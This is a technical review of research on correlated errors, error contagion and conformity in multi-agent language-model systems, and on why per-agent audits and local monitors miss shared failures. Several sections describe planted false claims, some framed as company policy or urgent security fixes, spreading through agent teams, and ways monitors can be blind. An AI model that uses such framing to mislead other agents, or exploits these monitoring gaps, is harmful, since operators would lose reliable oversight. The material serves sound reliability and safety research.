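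In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), the shared cause is the question itself. The analysis covers 2.5 million rough numerical estimates that fifteen open-weight models gave for 529 questions before any communication. The errors of agents in a team were almost uncorrelated on a given question once the average error on that question was subtracted. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those of two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. Averaging thirty agents on one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the agents had been unbiased on each question.

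### The composition law

Auditors often judge an agent by comparing its messages with those they expect from it. Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026) prove in *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* exactly how much such audits miss when they assess each agent separately.

Their measure of how far behaviour departs from expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the actual probability of message x and q(x) the expected one, then

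$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is large when agents often send messages that the auditor considered very unlikely.

Let p be the joint distribution of all the agents' messages, $p_v$ the distribution of agent v's messages alone, and $q_v$ what the auditor expects of agent v. Agent v's audit score is $D(p_v\|q_v)$. The total correlation Φ is the divergence between the joint distribution and the one that would hold if each agent behaved as it does now but independently of the others:

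$$\Phi = D\Bigl(p\,\Big\|\,\prod_v p_v\Bigr)$$

It is 0 only if the messages are independent. The composition law is

$$D\Bigl(p\,\Big\|\,\prod_v q_v\Bigr) = \sum_v D(p_v\,\|\,q_v) + \Phi$$

The left side is the joint divergence from expected behaviour. The proof takes two steps.

1. For any set of messages $x_v$, one from each agent, multiply and divide by the product of the $p_v$:

$$\log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_v q_v(x_v)} = \log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_v p_v(x_v)} + \sum_v \log_2\frac{p_v(x_v)}{q_v(x_v)}$$

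2. Average both sides over the messages that the agents actually send. The left side becomes the joint divergence, and the first term on the right becomes Φ. Each remaining term involves only one agent's message, so its average is that agent's audit score.

The law assumes that the auditor forms a separate expectation for each agent and multiplies them together, as if the agents were independent. It also requires the auditor to assign a nonzero probability to every message that can occur. The proof does not use the graph, so the law holds for any pattern of links, including none.

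Suppose the auditor in the 1,000-agent example correctly expects each agent to fail 1% of the time. Every audit score is then 0, but the joint divergence is about 25.5 bits, all of it total correlation. Better expectations for individual agents cannot reduce Φ, because Φ does not depend on the $q_v$. An auditor could account for the trigger only by forming a joint expectation for all the agents.

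Chergui and colleagues measured the gap with five agents that monitored a simulated mobile-phone cell. All five ran on the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent read its own selection of measurements plus one that they all shared, a count of failed handovers between cells. When the agents could not communicate, the total correlation made up 10% of the joint divergence, and this 10% came from the shared measurement alone. The proportion was 13% when the agents formed a chain and 23% when every agent read every other's messages.

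These percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for other networks, because the hidden share depends on how good the auditor's expectations are. Worse expectations raise the audit scores but leave Φ unchanged, so the hidden share falls even though the agents are just as dependent. Total correlation also doesn't measure harm, since it is positive even when all the agents report the same accurate reading.

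### How often different models make the same mistakes

If different models made unrelated mistakes, operators could avoid many common causes of failure by using several models. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

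Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms screening the same applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of the difference may be because the models correctly agreed on who suited the job, but checking a single firm could not have shown how many applicants were rejected by all of them.

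In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the answer options or the randomness of the output barely changed the correlation between their errors, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it.

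Newer models also err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The table gives the effective number of independent agents in several groups, calculated with the formula above. This number measures how much a group's average error varies, so it doesn't mean that two judges could replace nine.

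| Group | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 30 agents on one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 9 models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same 6 plus 5 smaller open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

### How much is due to difficulty

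Some of this agreement might arise only because certain questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed multiple-choice results from the two sources that Kim and colleagues used. They compared the models' agreement with the agreement expected from independent models that find the same questions and answer options difficult. Against this baseline, the excess correlation shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

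This does not prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, these seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. In the larger set, the models still formed two clusters, which seemed to reflect who had built them and what they were built from. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real shared structure.

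Studies that measure difficulty in other ways find that it explains less. Kohli measured it by disagreement among 100 human annotators. A majority vote of nine models was 72% accurate, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Difficulty explained only 7–14% of this gap. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of smaller models. Adjusting for it did not change the average correlation between leading models on one test, where it was 0.47, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. These results are compatible with those of Jo and colleagues if some questions are easy for people, or for small models, but mislead most leading models.

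When an operator's agents all receive the same question, they may fail together because the question is hard or because the models share a weakness. The failure is equally large either way, but the cause affects which remedy will work. A model from another family may avoid a weakness of one family, but it won't help with a question that every available model gets wrong.

### Varied models and varied inputs

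Suppose the 1,000 agents are split equally among several models. Each model has its own trigger, which is present 2% of the time and has the same effect as before. If the triggers are unrelated, mass failures occur as follows.

| Number of models | 50 or more agents fail at once | 200 or more fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% of the time | 2% of the time |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1.6% | practically never |

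Each agent still fails 1% of the time. Using two models doubles how often 50 or more agents fail together, because there are now two triggers, but it makes the largest failures very rare. Whether mixing models helps therefore depends on how many simultaneous failures the network can tolerate.

Using different models gives less protection when the same inputs trigger their failures. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's formula to versions written in different ways, for example by different models, by replacing the variance of θ with the covariance of the two versions' failure probabilities. If one version tends to succeed where the other fails, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent versions would. Operators should therefore look for models that fail on different inputs, and whether the models come from different companies is a poor guide to this.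 Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.4 both between leading models from different companies and between three Gemini models, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones.

Mixing models can also lower accuracy. In the test with 400 cases, a majority vote of the eleven models in the table was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second test the mixed group did better, 71% against 68%. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams that used only one of the five, but not significantly lower than the best such team's. Ron and colleagues had more success with majority votes among three programs, which reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

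Varied models don't help if they all read the same faulty source, so the inputs have to vary too. Operators can draw on separate data feeds, or clarify an ambiguous specification before every agent misreads it. There is less evidence for varied prompts. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent a different method for breaking down a problem, which lowered error by 4.6%, but the result wasn't significant after they corrected for the number of variants tested.

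Monitors need variety too. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts their wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a shared failure can then look like confirmation, since every agent and checker confidently gives the same answer. It recommends including human review and rule-based checks, which don't depend on a language model.

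Cutting communication links does not remove a common cause. The 1,000 agents had no links, and the agents studied by Chergui and colleagues remained dependent even when they could not communicate. Cutting links can still reduce the dependence that comes from agents influencing each other, which made up more than half of the hidden share in the fully connected group. Operators therefore need to know which mechanism is causing the dependence, and the later section on measurement explains how to tell them apart.

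Communication can also hide a common cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that after agents on the same model debated their estimates, their answers differed from one another by 93% less, but the error they shared barely changed. A monitor that treated disagreement as a warning sign would have had less disagreement to detect after the debate.

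## Errors that spread from agent to agent

A common cause makes many agents fail at once, but an error can also start with one agent and spread to others through messages, as o3's invented contact list did in the AI Village. Whether the error dies out or takes over depends largely on the reproduction number R, the average number of additional agents that each affected agent passes it to. Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases, and several research groups applied it to AI agents in 2026.

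### Small and large outbreaks

A branching process models how a false claim spreads from one agent when each agent that adopts it passes it on to a random number of others. The model describes the early stage of spread in a large network, when few of the agents the claim reaches have seen it before. If agents have many recipients and each recipient adopts the claim with a small probability, the number of new adopters per agent follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance both equal R.

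1. The first agent passes the error to R others on average, they pass it to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average outbreak has 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) agents.
2. An outbreak consists of the first agent plus a separate outbreak for each agent it passes the error to. Let V be the variance of the size. The randomness inside these outbreaks contributes RV, and the randomness in their number contributes R/(1 − R)². Solving V = RV + R/(1 − R)² gives

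$$V = \frac{R}{(1-R)^3}$$

3. If R is above 1, an outbreak may keep growing until it runs out of new agents. Let s be the probability of this. Each agent passes the error to Rs agents, on average, whose own outbreaks keep growing. An outbreak dies out only if the first agent has no such recipients, which has probability $e^{-Rs}$ under the Poisson distribution. Therefore

$$1 - s = e^{-Rs}$$

At R = 0.8 the variance is 100, and at R = 0.95 it is 7,600. The table gives the square roots.

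| R | Error stops at the first agent | Average outbreak | Standard deviation | Chance of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 5 agents | 10 | none |
| 0.95 | 39% | 20 agents | 87 | none |
| 1.05 | 35% | grows with the network | – | 9% |
| 1.2 | 30% | grows with the network | – | 31% |

The average size of an outbreak is a poor guide to its typical size. At R = 0.95, more than half of all outbreaks involve only one or two agents, but a few very large ones raise the average to 20. At R = 1.2, about half involve no more than four agents, but 31% become large. If any agent can pass the error to any other, a large outbreak also reaches about 31% of the network, because the probability that an agent avoids the error follows the same equation as the probability that an outbreak stays small.

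### What a local monitor sees on either side of R = 1

A radius-2 monitor centred on the first agent observes 1 + R + R² affected agents on average. That is 2.4 agents at R = 0.8, 2.9 at R = 0.95 and 3.6 at R = 1.2, although the full outbreaks range from a few agents to a third of the network.

Watching a single hand-off provides even less information. Suppose every agent sends its messages to ten others. R is 0.95 if each recipient adopts an error 9.5% of the time, and 1.05 if it does so 10.5% of the time. For one hand-off, the total variation distance between these cases is only 0.01, so by the earlier bound on detectors, a monitor can barely distinguish them. Watching all ten recipients raises the distance only to about 0.04. Operators need to combine data from many hand-offs to tell the cases apart, and the section on measurement covers how many.

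*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured real hand-offs between language models. The receiving agent had its own evidence about a question and also saw another agent's draft answer. Across five receiving models and five sets of tasks, receivers gave 2,667 correct answers without the draft, and 297 of these (11.1%) became wrong when they saw it. In the worst combination of model and task, 32% became wrong. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the changed answers and found that 77 repeated the draft's exact wrong answer. The same error can therefore pass from agent to agent, as the branching model assumes.

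At a rate of 11.1% per recipient, R would be about 0.4 in a group chat of five agents and about 1.6 in one of fifteen. The agents would respond to each message in the same way in both chats, so a test of single hand-offs could not show which chat was at risk. These values are only illustrative, because the experiment stopped after one hand-off and the 11.1% includes cases where the draft was right. The rate for wrong drafts is higher.

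### Networks with unequal agents

When some agents have more recipients than others, a single average is not enough, so let $K_{ij}$ be the expected number of times that agent j, while it holds the error, causes agent i to adopt it. Multiplying the matrix K by a vector of the agents now in error gives the expected next generation of errors. After many generations, the total usually grows or shrinks by a constant factor each generation. This factor is the spectral radius of K, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it serves as R here. It never exceeds the largest row sum of K, so a bound on row sums, such as Dobrushin's, also bounds R.

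Suppose a manager exchanges messages with 36 workers, who don't write to one another, and an error crosses each link with probability 0.2 in either direction. A manager in error passes the error to 7.2 workers on average, and each of them passes it back with probability 0.2. The error therefore returns to the manager an average of 1.44 times after two steps, which means it grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. Yet the average agent passes the error to only 0.39 others, because nearly all the agents are workers, so an operator who looked only at this average would conclude that errors die out.

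The spectral radius counts these returns as new cases, so it is a good guide only if the manager can drop the error and later adopt it again. If agents never adopt the same error twice, this outbreak ends once the manager has passed the error to the workers.

### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for containment

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, follow one false claim through a network in which each agent is in one of four states:

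- Susceptible: the agent has neither the claim nor a correction in its current context.
- Exposed: it has received the claim but not repeated it.
- Infectious: it asserts the claim, relies on it or passes it on as true.
- Corrected: it rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim and becomes infectious, or rejects it and becomes corrected. An infectious agent stays so until something corrects it. A susceptible agent can also check the claim in advance, and a corrected agent becomes susceptible again when it loses the evidence, for instance because a long conversation pushes it out of the context. The matrix of expected transmissions is

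$$K_{ij} = u_i\,a_i\,\frac{T_{ij}}{\gamma_j}$$

where $u_i$ is the share of time agent i spends without a correction, $a_i$ is the probability that it adopts the claim instead of rejecting it, $T_{ij}$ is the rate at which j sends it the claim, and $\gamma_j$ is the rate at which j gets corrected. Suppose agent i lacks a correction half the time and adopts 40% of the claims it receives, and agent j sends the claim three times an hour for half an hour on average. Then $K_{ij}$ = 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.3.

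Under their threshold theorem, a small amount of the error dies out if the spectral radius of K is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The theorem is exact only for equations that treat neighbouring agents' states as independent. In a real, finite network, an error can die out by chance even when the spectral radius is above 1.

Links also make agents more accurate, because an agent can compare its answer with its neighbours'. Niu and colleagues quantify this benefit by assuming that an agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours', and that each answer is right independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65% and the agent must be right 90% of the time, it needs 16 neighbours.

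Suppose each link exposes the recipient to the claim an average of 0.12 times while the sender is infectious. If all agents have the same probability q of adopting the claim when exposed, R is 0.12q times the spectral radius of the graph. The spectral radius of an undirected graph is at least the average number of links per agent, so it is at least 16 here. The possible designs for 32 agents depend on q as follows.

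| Probability of adoption, q | R with 16 links each | Designs that are accurate and contain errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | any network with at least 16 links per agent |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | from 16 to 24 links, if all agents have the same number |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | none |

Two of the assumptions limit what designers can conclude. The first is that agents err independently, whereas language models tend to err together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 17 answers are worth only about four independent ones, yet every neighbour still adds a route for errors. The second is that agents follow the majority when accuracy is calculated, but a single message may be enough to mislead them when the spread of errors is calculated. An agent that always waited for a majority would be much harder to mislead.

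Still, the conflict itself has some experimental support. Gong and colleagues found that removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the task, while removing correct ones lowered it by 21 to 25 points.

### When extra links don't raise R

The conflict depends on each new link adding exposure. Niu and colleagues also consider senders that divide a fixed total exposure b among all their recipients. One infectious agent then causes qb new adoptions on average, whether it has two recipients or twenty. The expected number of new adoptions therefore changes by a factor of qb in every generation, so R = qb for every network in which each agent has at least one recipient.

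A group chat in which everyone reads each message is closer to fixed exposure per link. An agent that can consult only three other agents per task is closer to a fixed budget, however many it could choose from. Operators therefore cannot tell from the number of links alone whether a denser network is riskier.

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of their model with 32 agents and counted an outbreak as large if at least seven agents became infectious. With exposure fixed per link and q = 1/3, increasing the number of links from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with large outbreaks from 4.6% to 19.6%. This share did not jump suddenly at R = 1, which is normal in a small network. With a fixed budget and R held at 1.2, the share still varied between 16% and 28% depending on the number of links, so R alone does not determine how far an error spreads.

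### Six copies of Grok

The same paper includes an experiment with six copies of xAI's grok-4.3, connected in three ways. Each agent had two neighbours in a ring, four in a denser network, and all five others in the complete network. Niu and colleagues wrote 36 fictional questions with two possible answers. For each question and network, they made one agent assert the wrong answer and asked its neighbours for their answers. Every other agent had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The prompt described a neighbour's wrong report as 80% reliable.

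| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours who adopted the error (36 questions) | Share of exposed neighbours who adopted it | Share of the other five agents who ever adopted it (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | one third | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | one third | 33% |

More links led to more first-generation errors only because more agents received the claim. The results follow almost entirely from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model went with whichever source had the higher stated reliability and answered "unsure" in a tie. Two of the six private sources had a reliability below 80%, so a third of exposed agents adopted the error, and the average error counts are one third of 2, 4 and 5. The experiment confirms that the set-up worked as intended, but it does not measure how readily agents believe false claims when nobody tells them how reliable each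 source is.

It also shows that a first-generation R above 1 does not imply continued growth in a small network. The first agent passed the error to more than one of its five neighbours on average, but the spread stopped there because all six agents had already heard the claim.

### Cascades in existing agent software

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular packages for building teams of agents. Two arranged the agents in a chain, two in a star around a manager, and two in a mesh where every agent reads everything. Each team had three or four agents. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. All of them did in five of the packages, and 89% did in the sixth, which used a chain. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the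 spread.

In the star networks, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 16% of agents in one package and 10% in the other.

The wording mattered even more. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into the messages without justification, it almost never reached the final product in most settings, although in one package it did on 47% of mathematics tasks. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final product in 32% to 100% of tasks. R can therefore be low for one claim and high for another in the same network, so operators who test with crude errors may underestimate the risk from plausible ones.

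Their mathematical model has much weaker support than these counts. In it, an agent in error passes the error along each link with probability β per round and drops it with probability δ. If ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the graph, a small error should grow when

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

The researchers fitted β and δ to runs in which five agents passed on a meaningless codeword, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. The curves fitted well, but counting codewords measures only copying, not whether agents believe an error. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents that had the codeword hardly ever dropped it, and almost any network with a loop was above the threshold. When the researchers added a filter that checked messages, the two networks for which they report fitted values stayed slightly above the threshold, yet the error reached only 4–18%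 of agents by the end of the runs. In runs this short, how fast an error spreads matters more than whether it would eventually keep spreading.

### Reproduction numbers without counted transmissions

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports reproduction numbers for a team of six agents built on three different models. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while an attacker introduced false claims. The ring network did best, and the scale-free network, in which a few agents have most of the links, did worst.

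| Network | Share of claims that were false | Reported R |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 0.86 |
| Complete | 12.6% | 1.13 |
| Scale-free | 13.9% | 1.21 |

Jamshidi identifies false claims by checking the agents' outputs, but calculates R from a formula instead of counting who passed an error to whom. The formula gives the probability that one agent adopts another's claim, based on the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and their positions in the network. R is the average row sum of these probabilities, which can be far below the spectral radius, as in the network with one manager and 36 workers. The reported values are also inconsistent. For runs without an attack, R is 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another, and a third table gives 0.34 for a single agent, which has no other agent to pass errors to. The ordering of the networks is therefore more credible than the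 claim that two of them crossed a threshold.

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) examines how preferences for styles of answer, such as step-by-step reasoning, spread between agents, rather than how false claims spread. Three agents running on the same DeepSeek model judged one another's answers, and a fixed rule shifted each agent towards the styles that won. After 20 rounds of judgement by another agent, the average shifts in an agent's mix of styles ranged from 14% to 30%. The product of the shifts along a chain of three hand-offs was only about 1.3%, but in a complete network all three agents' mixes became slightly more concentrated.

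Liu arranges the shifts in a matrix and reports a spectral radius of 1.39, which would suggest amplification. But the matrix has a 1 for each agent's influence on itself, so any positive influence between agents puts the spectral radius above 1. Liu's formulas imply that it is about 0.39 without those entries. Judges that tossed a coin moved the agents' styles by 13% on average, compared with 20% for real judges, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the measured influence may therefore be random movement. The reported spectral radius increased when all the agents had the same neutral instructions. Liu attributes this to preferences built into the model they share, which would be a common cause of the agents' shifts.

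Readers also need to check what a study counts as spread. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), "error amplification" is a team's error rate divided by that of a single agent. This ratio can be high even if no error passes between agents. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), an automatic scoring model marked agents as wrong when they were pointing out a teammate's mistake. An estimate of R based on such scores would count these corrections as errors that had spread.

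### Workflows without loops

A one-way chain shows most clearly why R can be the wrong measure. No message ever returns to an earlier agent, so after as many steps as there are agents, no messages are left in circulation. The spectral radius is therefore 0, and by the threshold of Xie and colleagues, an error should not grow. Yet in their test, a codeword reached 92% of the agents in such a chain, because each agent passed it to the next without it having to multiply.

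When a workflow has a definite end, analysts can instead follow the error through each step. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same task with and without an inserted error and measured how much the error changed each agent's input and output. They used these paired runs to estimate how strongly each agent passes on different kinds of error, such as wrong facts or unsupported claims. They then combined the estimates along the workflow's links, treating each repetition of a feedback loop as a new step. This method requires no threshold because the number of steps is finite.

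Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows with three Qwen models. Its predictions of the final output's sensitivity had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured values, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that predicted the final output directly. Someone who knows how the agents are connected can therefore learn a good deal about the whole network by combining local measurements. But the scores measure how much the content changes, not how often the task fails.

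The position of a check in a workflow also affects how many errors it catches. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of financial analysis agents in which each agent received only the previous agent's text, not the source documents. The probability that an error escaped a check rose from 24.6% early in the chain to 89.3% near its end, because agents had turned a figure that could be looked up into a confident narrative. Checking only the final output reduced the share of surviving errors from 60.7% to 58.4%.

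Errors can also pass through several steps before they become visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops (range two to eight) between an error's origin and its first symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. Not every recorded hop is a link between agents, but a monitor that looks only one link back from the symptom may still miss the origin.

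### Random drift

Errors can build up even if no agent amplifies what it receives. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B update a number and two other values through 12 steps of arithmetic. In a chain, one agent performed each step. In a star, four agents proposed a result for each step and a judge decided. In a mesh, four agents saw one another's proposals, revised their own and took a majority vote. They ran each arrangement 100 times.

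| Network | Spectral radius of the influence measure | Total error over 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 |

The influence measure is a version of the earlier total influence that gives less weight to longer routes. The chain has the lowest spectral radius because it has no loops, but it accumulated the most error. Parks and Alharthi explain this by random drift, meaning that every agent adds a small mistake of its own. If $e_t$ is the error after step t, then

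$$e_{t+1} = L\,e_t + \eta_t$$

where L is the factor by which a step multiplies the error it receives, and $\eta_t$ is the new mistake, with standard deviation σ. The spectral radius describes what happens to an existing error, which is the role of L here, and ignores the new mistakes. With σ = 1, the typical error after 20 steps is 1.7 if L = 0.8, 4.5 if L = 1, and 58 if L = 1.2. At L = 1 nothing amplifies the error, but it still grows with the square root of the number of steps.

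Averaging k independent proposals at each step divides the new error by √k. With four proposals, the chain should accumulate twice as much error as the star or the mesh. The actual ratios were 1.8 for the star and 1.7 for the mesh. Mistakes shared between agents would reduce the benefit of averaging, and by the paper's formula, a correlation of about 0.1 between the agents' errors would be enough to explain the gap.

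Drift is a plausible explanation, but this experiment doesn't rule out amplification. The derivation assumes that no step enlarges an existing error, yet the task's rules multiply the number by 1.25 in some cases and by 0.75 in others. A wrong result can also trigger the wrong rule at the next step. The experiment tested only three networks, with one small model and one task, which is too little to rank designs in general.

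Drift and amplification need different checks. An amplifying error is a single claim that operators can trace from agent to agent, and blocking it early prevents the later copies. Drift has no single origin. If each of 12 agents alters a figure by about 1% in a random direction, the final figure is typically off by about 3.5%. If they all alter it in the same direction, it is off by about 12%. A monitor that allows a 2% deviation at each hand-off will usually pass every step. To detect the drift, operators have to compare the last agent's figure with the original source.

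## Experiments on conformity among language-model agents

An agent may repeat an error from a single message, or it may adopt an opinion because many others hold it. Since 2024, researchers have measured this conformity by showing language models different majorities and counting the models' answers. The results often fit the formula for P(A) given at the start, so researchers can use the theory of phase transitions to predict what a whole group will do. But the fitted values vary widely with the model, the wording of the prompt and the number of other agents each agent sees.

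### The first consensus experiments

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether agents can agree on an arbitrary choice. Half the agents in a group started with opinion "k" and half with opinion "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and replied with the opinion it wanted to support. Groups of 50 agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus or OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs. Groups of the same size running on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never became unanimous.

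For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of picking the first opinion closely followed the earlier formula for P(A) without bias. The researchers write the coupling J as β and call it the majority force. (In the sections on chains and grids, β stood for the strength of a single link.)

The names of the opinions also affected the models' choices. The models strongly preferred an opinion named "yes" to one named "no", and they had a slight preference even when the names were "k" and "z". The researchers cancelled this slight preference by swapping the names at random during each run.

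### Fifty agents and a hundred disagreements

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the same three researchers and others chose topics on which models do have leanings and tested whether a majority could override those leanings. They used 100 pairs of opposing positions, from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "cats" and "dogs". The nine models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and seven open-weight models. For models with a reasoning mode, the researchers switched it off or set it to its minimum.

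The 50 agents in each group again saw one another's opinions. They had no memory, and the prompt did not tell an agent which opinion it currently held. At every step the researchers gave the agents new random names and shuffled the list. With bias included, the formula for the probability of picking the first option can be written as

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\bigl\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\bigr\}$$

The parameter h is the bias divided by the coupling, so it measures how large an opposing majority the agent's bias can offset. With h = 0.1, for example, an agent is equally likely to pick either option when m = −0.1, meaning that 55% of the others hold B. This curve fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair.

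Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 70–80% of agents started on "biological sex classification", some runs ended on that option and others on "gender self-identification". When 90% started there, almost every run ended there. The same model always returned to "renewable energy" when the alternative was "fossil fuels". Groups on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B returned to their preferred option even on the gender question.

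Collective misalignment is the researchers' term for a group settling on the option it would not have reached from an even start. The misalignment is with the agents' own leanings, not with human values, so a group of cat-preferring agents that settles on dogs also counts.

### When a group can settle against its own leaning

The Curie–Weiss model, from physics, describes a network in which everyone influences everyone equally. It is simple enough that we can calculate exactly when a group can lock in to the option its agents disfavour. Suppose the agents lean towards A, so h is positive.

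1. Count A as +1 and B as −1. An agent that revises then has an average score of 2P(m) − 1 = tanh[β(m + h)]. In a large group, m moves towards this value and comes to rest when

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

2. Plotted against m, the right-hand side is an S-shaped curve, and the group can rest wherever it crosses the diagonal. One crossing always lies at a positive m, where A has the majority. If β is large and h is small, there are two more at negative m. The lower one is a stable B majority, because the curve is flatter than the diagonal there and small disturbances shrink. The other is a tipping point, where the curve is steeper and disturbances grow.

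3. As h increases, the two negative crossings approach each other and merge. At that moment the curve touches the diagonal, so its slope is exactly 1. The slope at a crossing is β(1 − m²), which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). This has a solution other than zero only if β is greater than 1.

4. Solving the equation in step 1 for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m. Inserting the value of m from step 3 gives the largest bias at which a B majority can last:

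$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

A group can lock in to the disfavoured option if β is above 1 and h is below this boundary. Dobrushin's condition gives almost the same threshold for β, because each of the N − 1 other agents can change an agent's probability by at most about β/(N − 1), so that agent's row of influences adds up to about β.

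With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the boundary is 0.266, so lock-in is possible. The table shows how a large group of agents with these parameters moves from different starting points.

| Share of the others on A | Probability that the agent picks A | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| 98.7% | 98.7% | stays there |
| 50% | 60% | moves towards A |
| 40% | 40% | hardly moves (tipping point) |
| 30% | 23% | moves towards B |
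| 10% | 6% | moves towards B |
| 3.5% | 3.5% | stays there |

A group of agents can settle with 96.5% of its members on B even though each agent, when shown evenly split peers, picks A 60% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the 60% result might wrongly expect the group to favour A. No single test setting is enough to detect the problem, but the evaluator can find it without a group experiment by measuring the agent's whole response curve and comparing the two percentages in each row of the table.

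Once the group has settled on B, a monitor that checks each agent separately detects no problem, because every agent responds to its list exactly as it did in testing.

In a finite group, the B majority is metastable. The same formula gives an average time before it ends of a few hundred rounds for 20 agents and tens of thousands for 50. In each round, agents make one revision each on average.

### How many opinion pairs can lock in

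The researchers fitted β and h for each model on each opinion pair and compared them with the boundary. Lock-in was possible for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT (the GPT-5 mini model).

They then picked 20 pairs at random for each model and ran each pair ten times, with 95% of the agents starting on the disfavoured option. Below the boundary, the groups stayed on the disfavoured option, and above it they returned to the favoured one. This is weaker support than it may seem, because an agent without memory responds to a given list in the same way whether it is alone or in a group. The runs therefore mainly confirm that a formula for very large groups also works for 50 agents.

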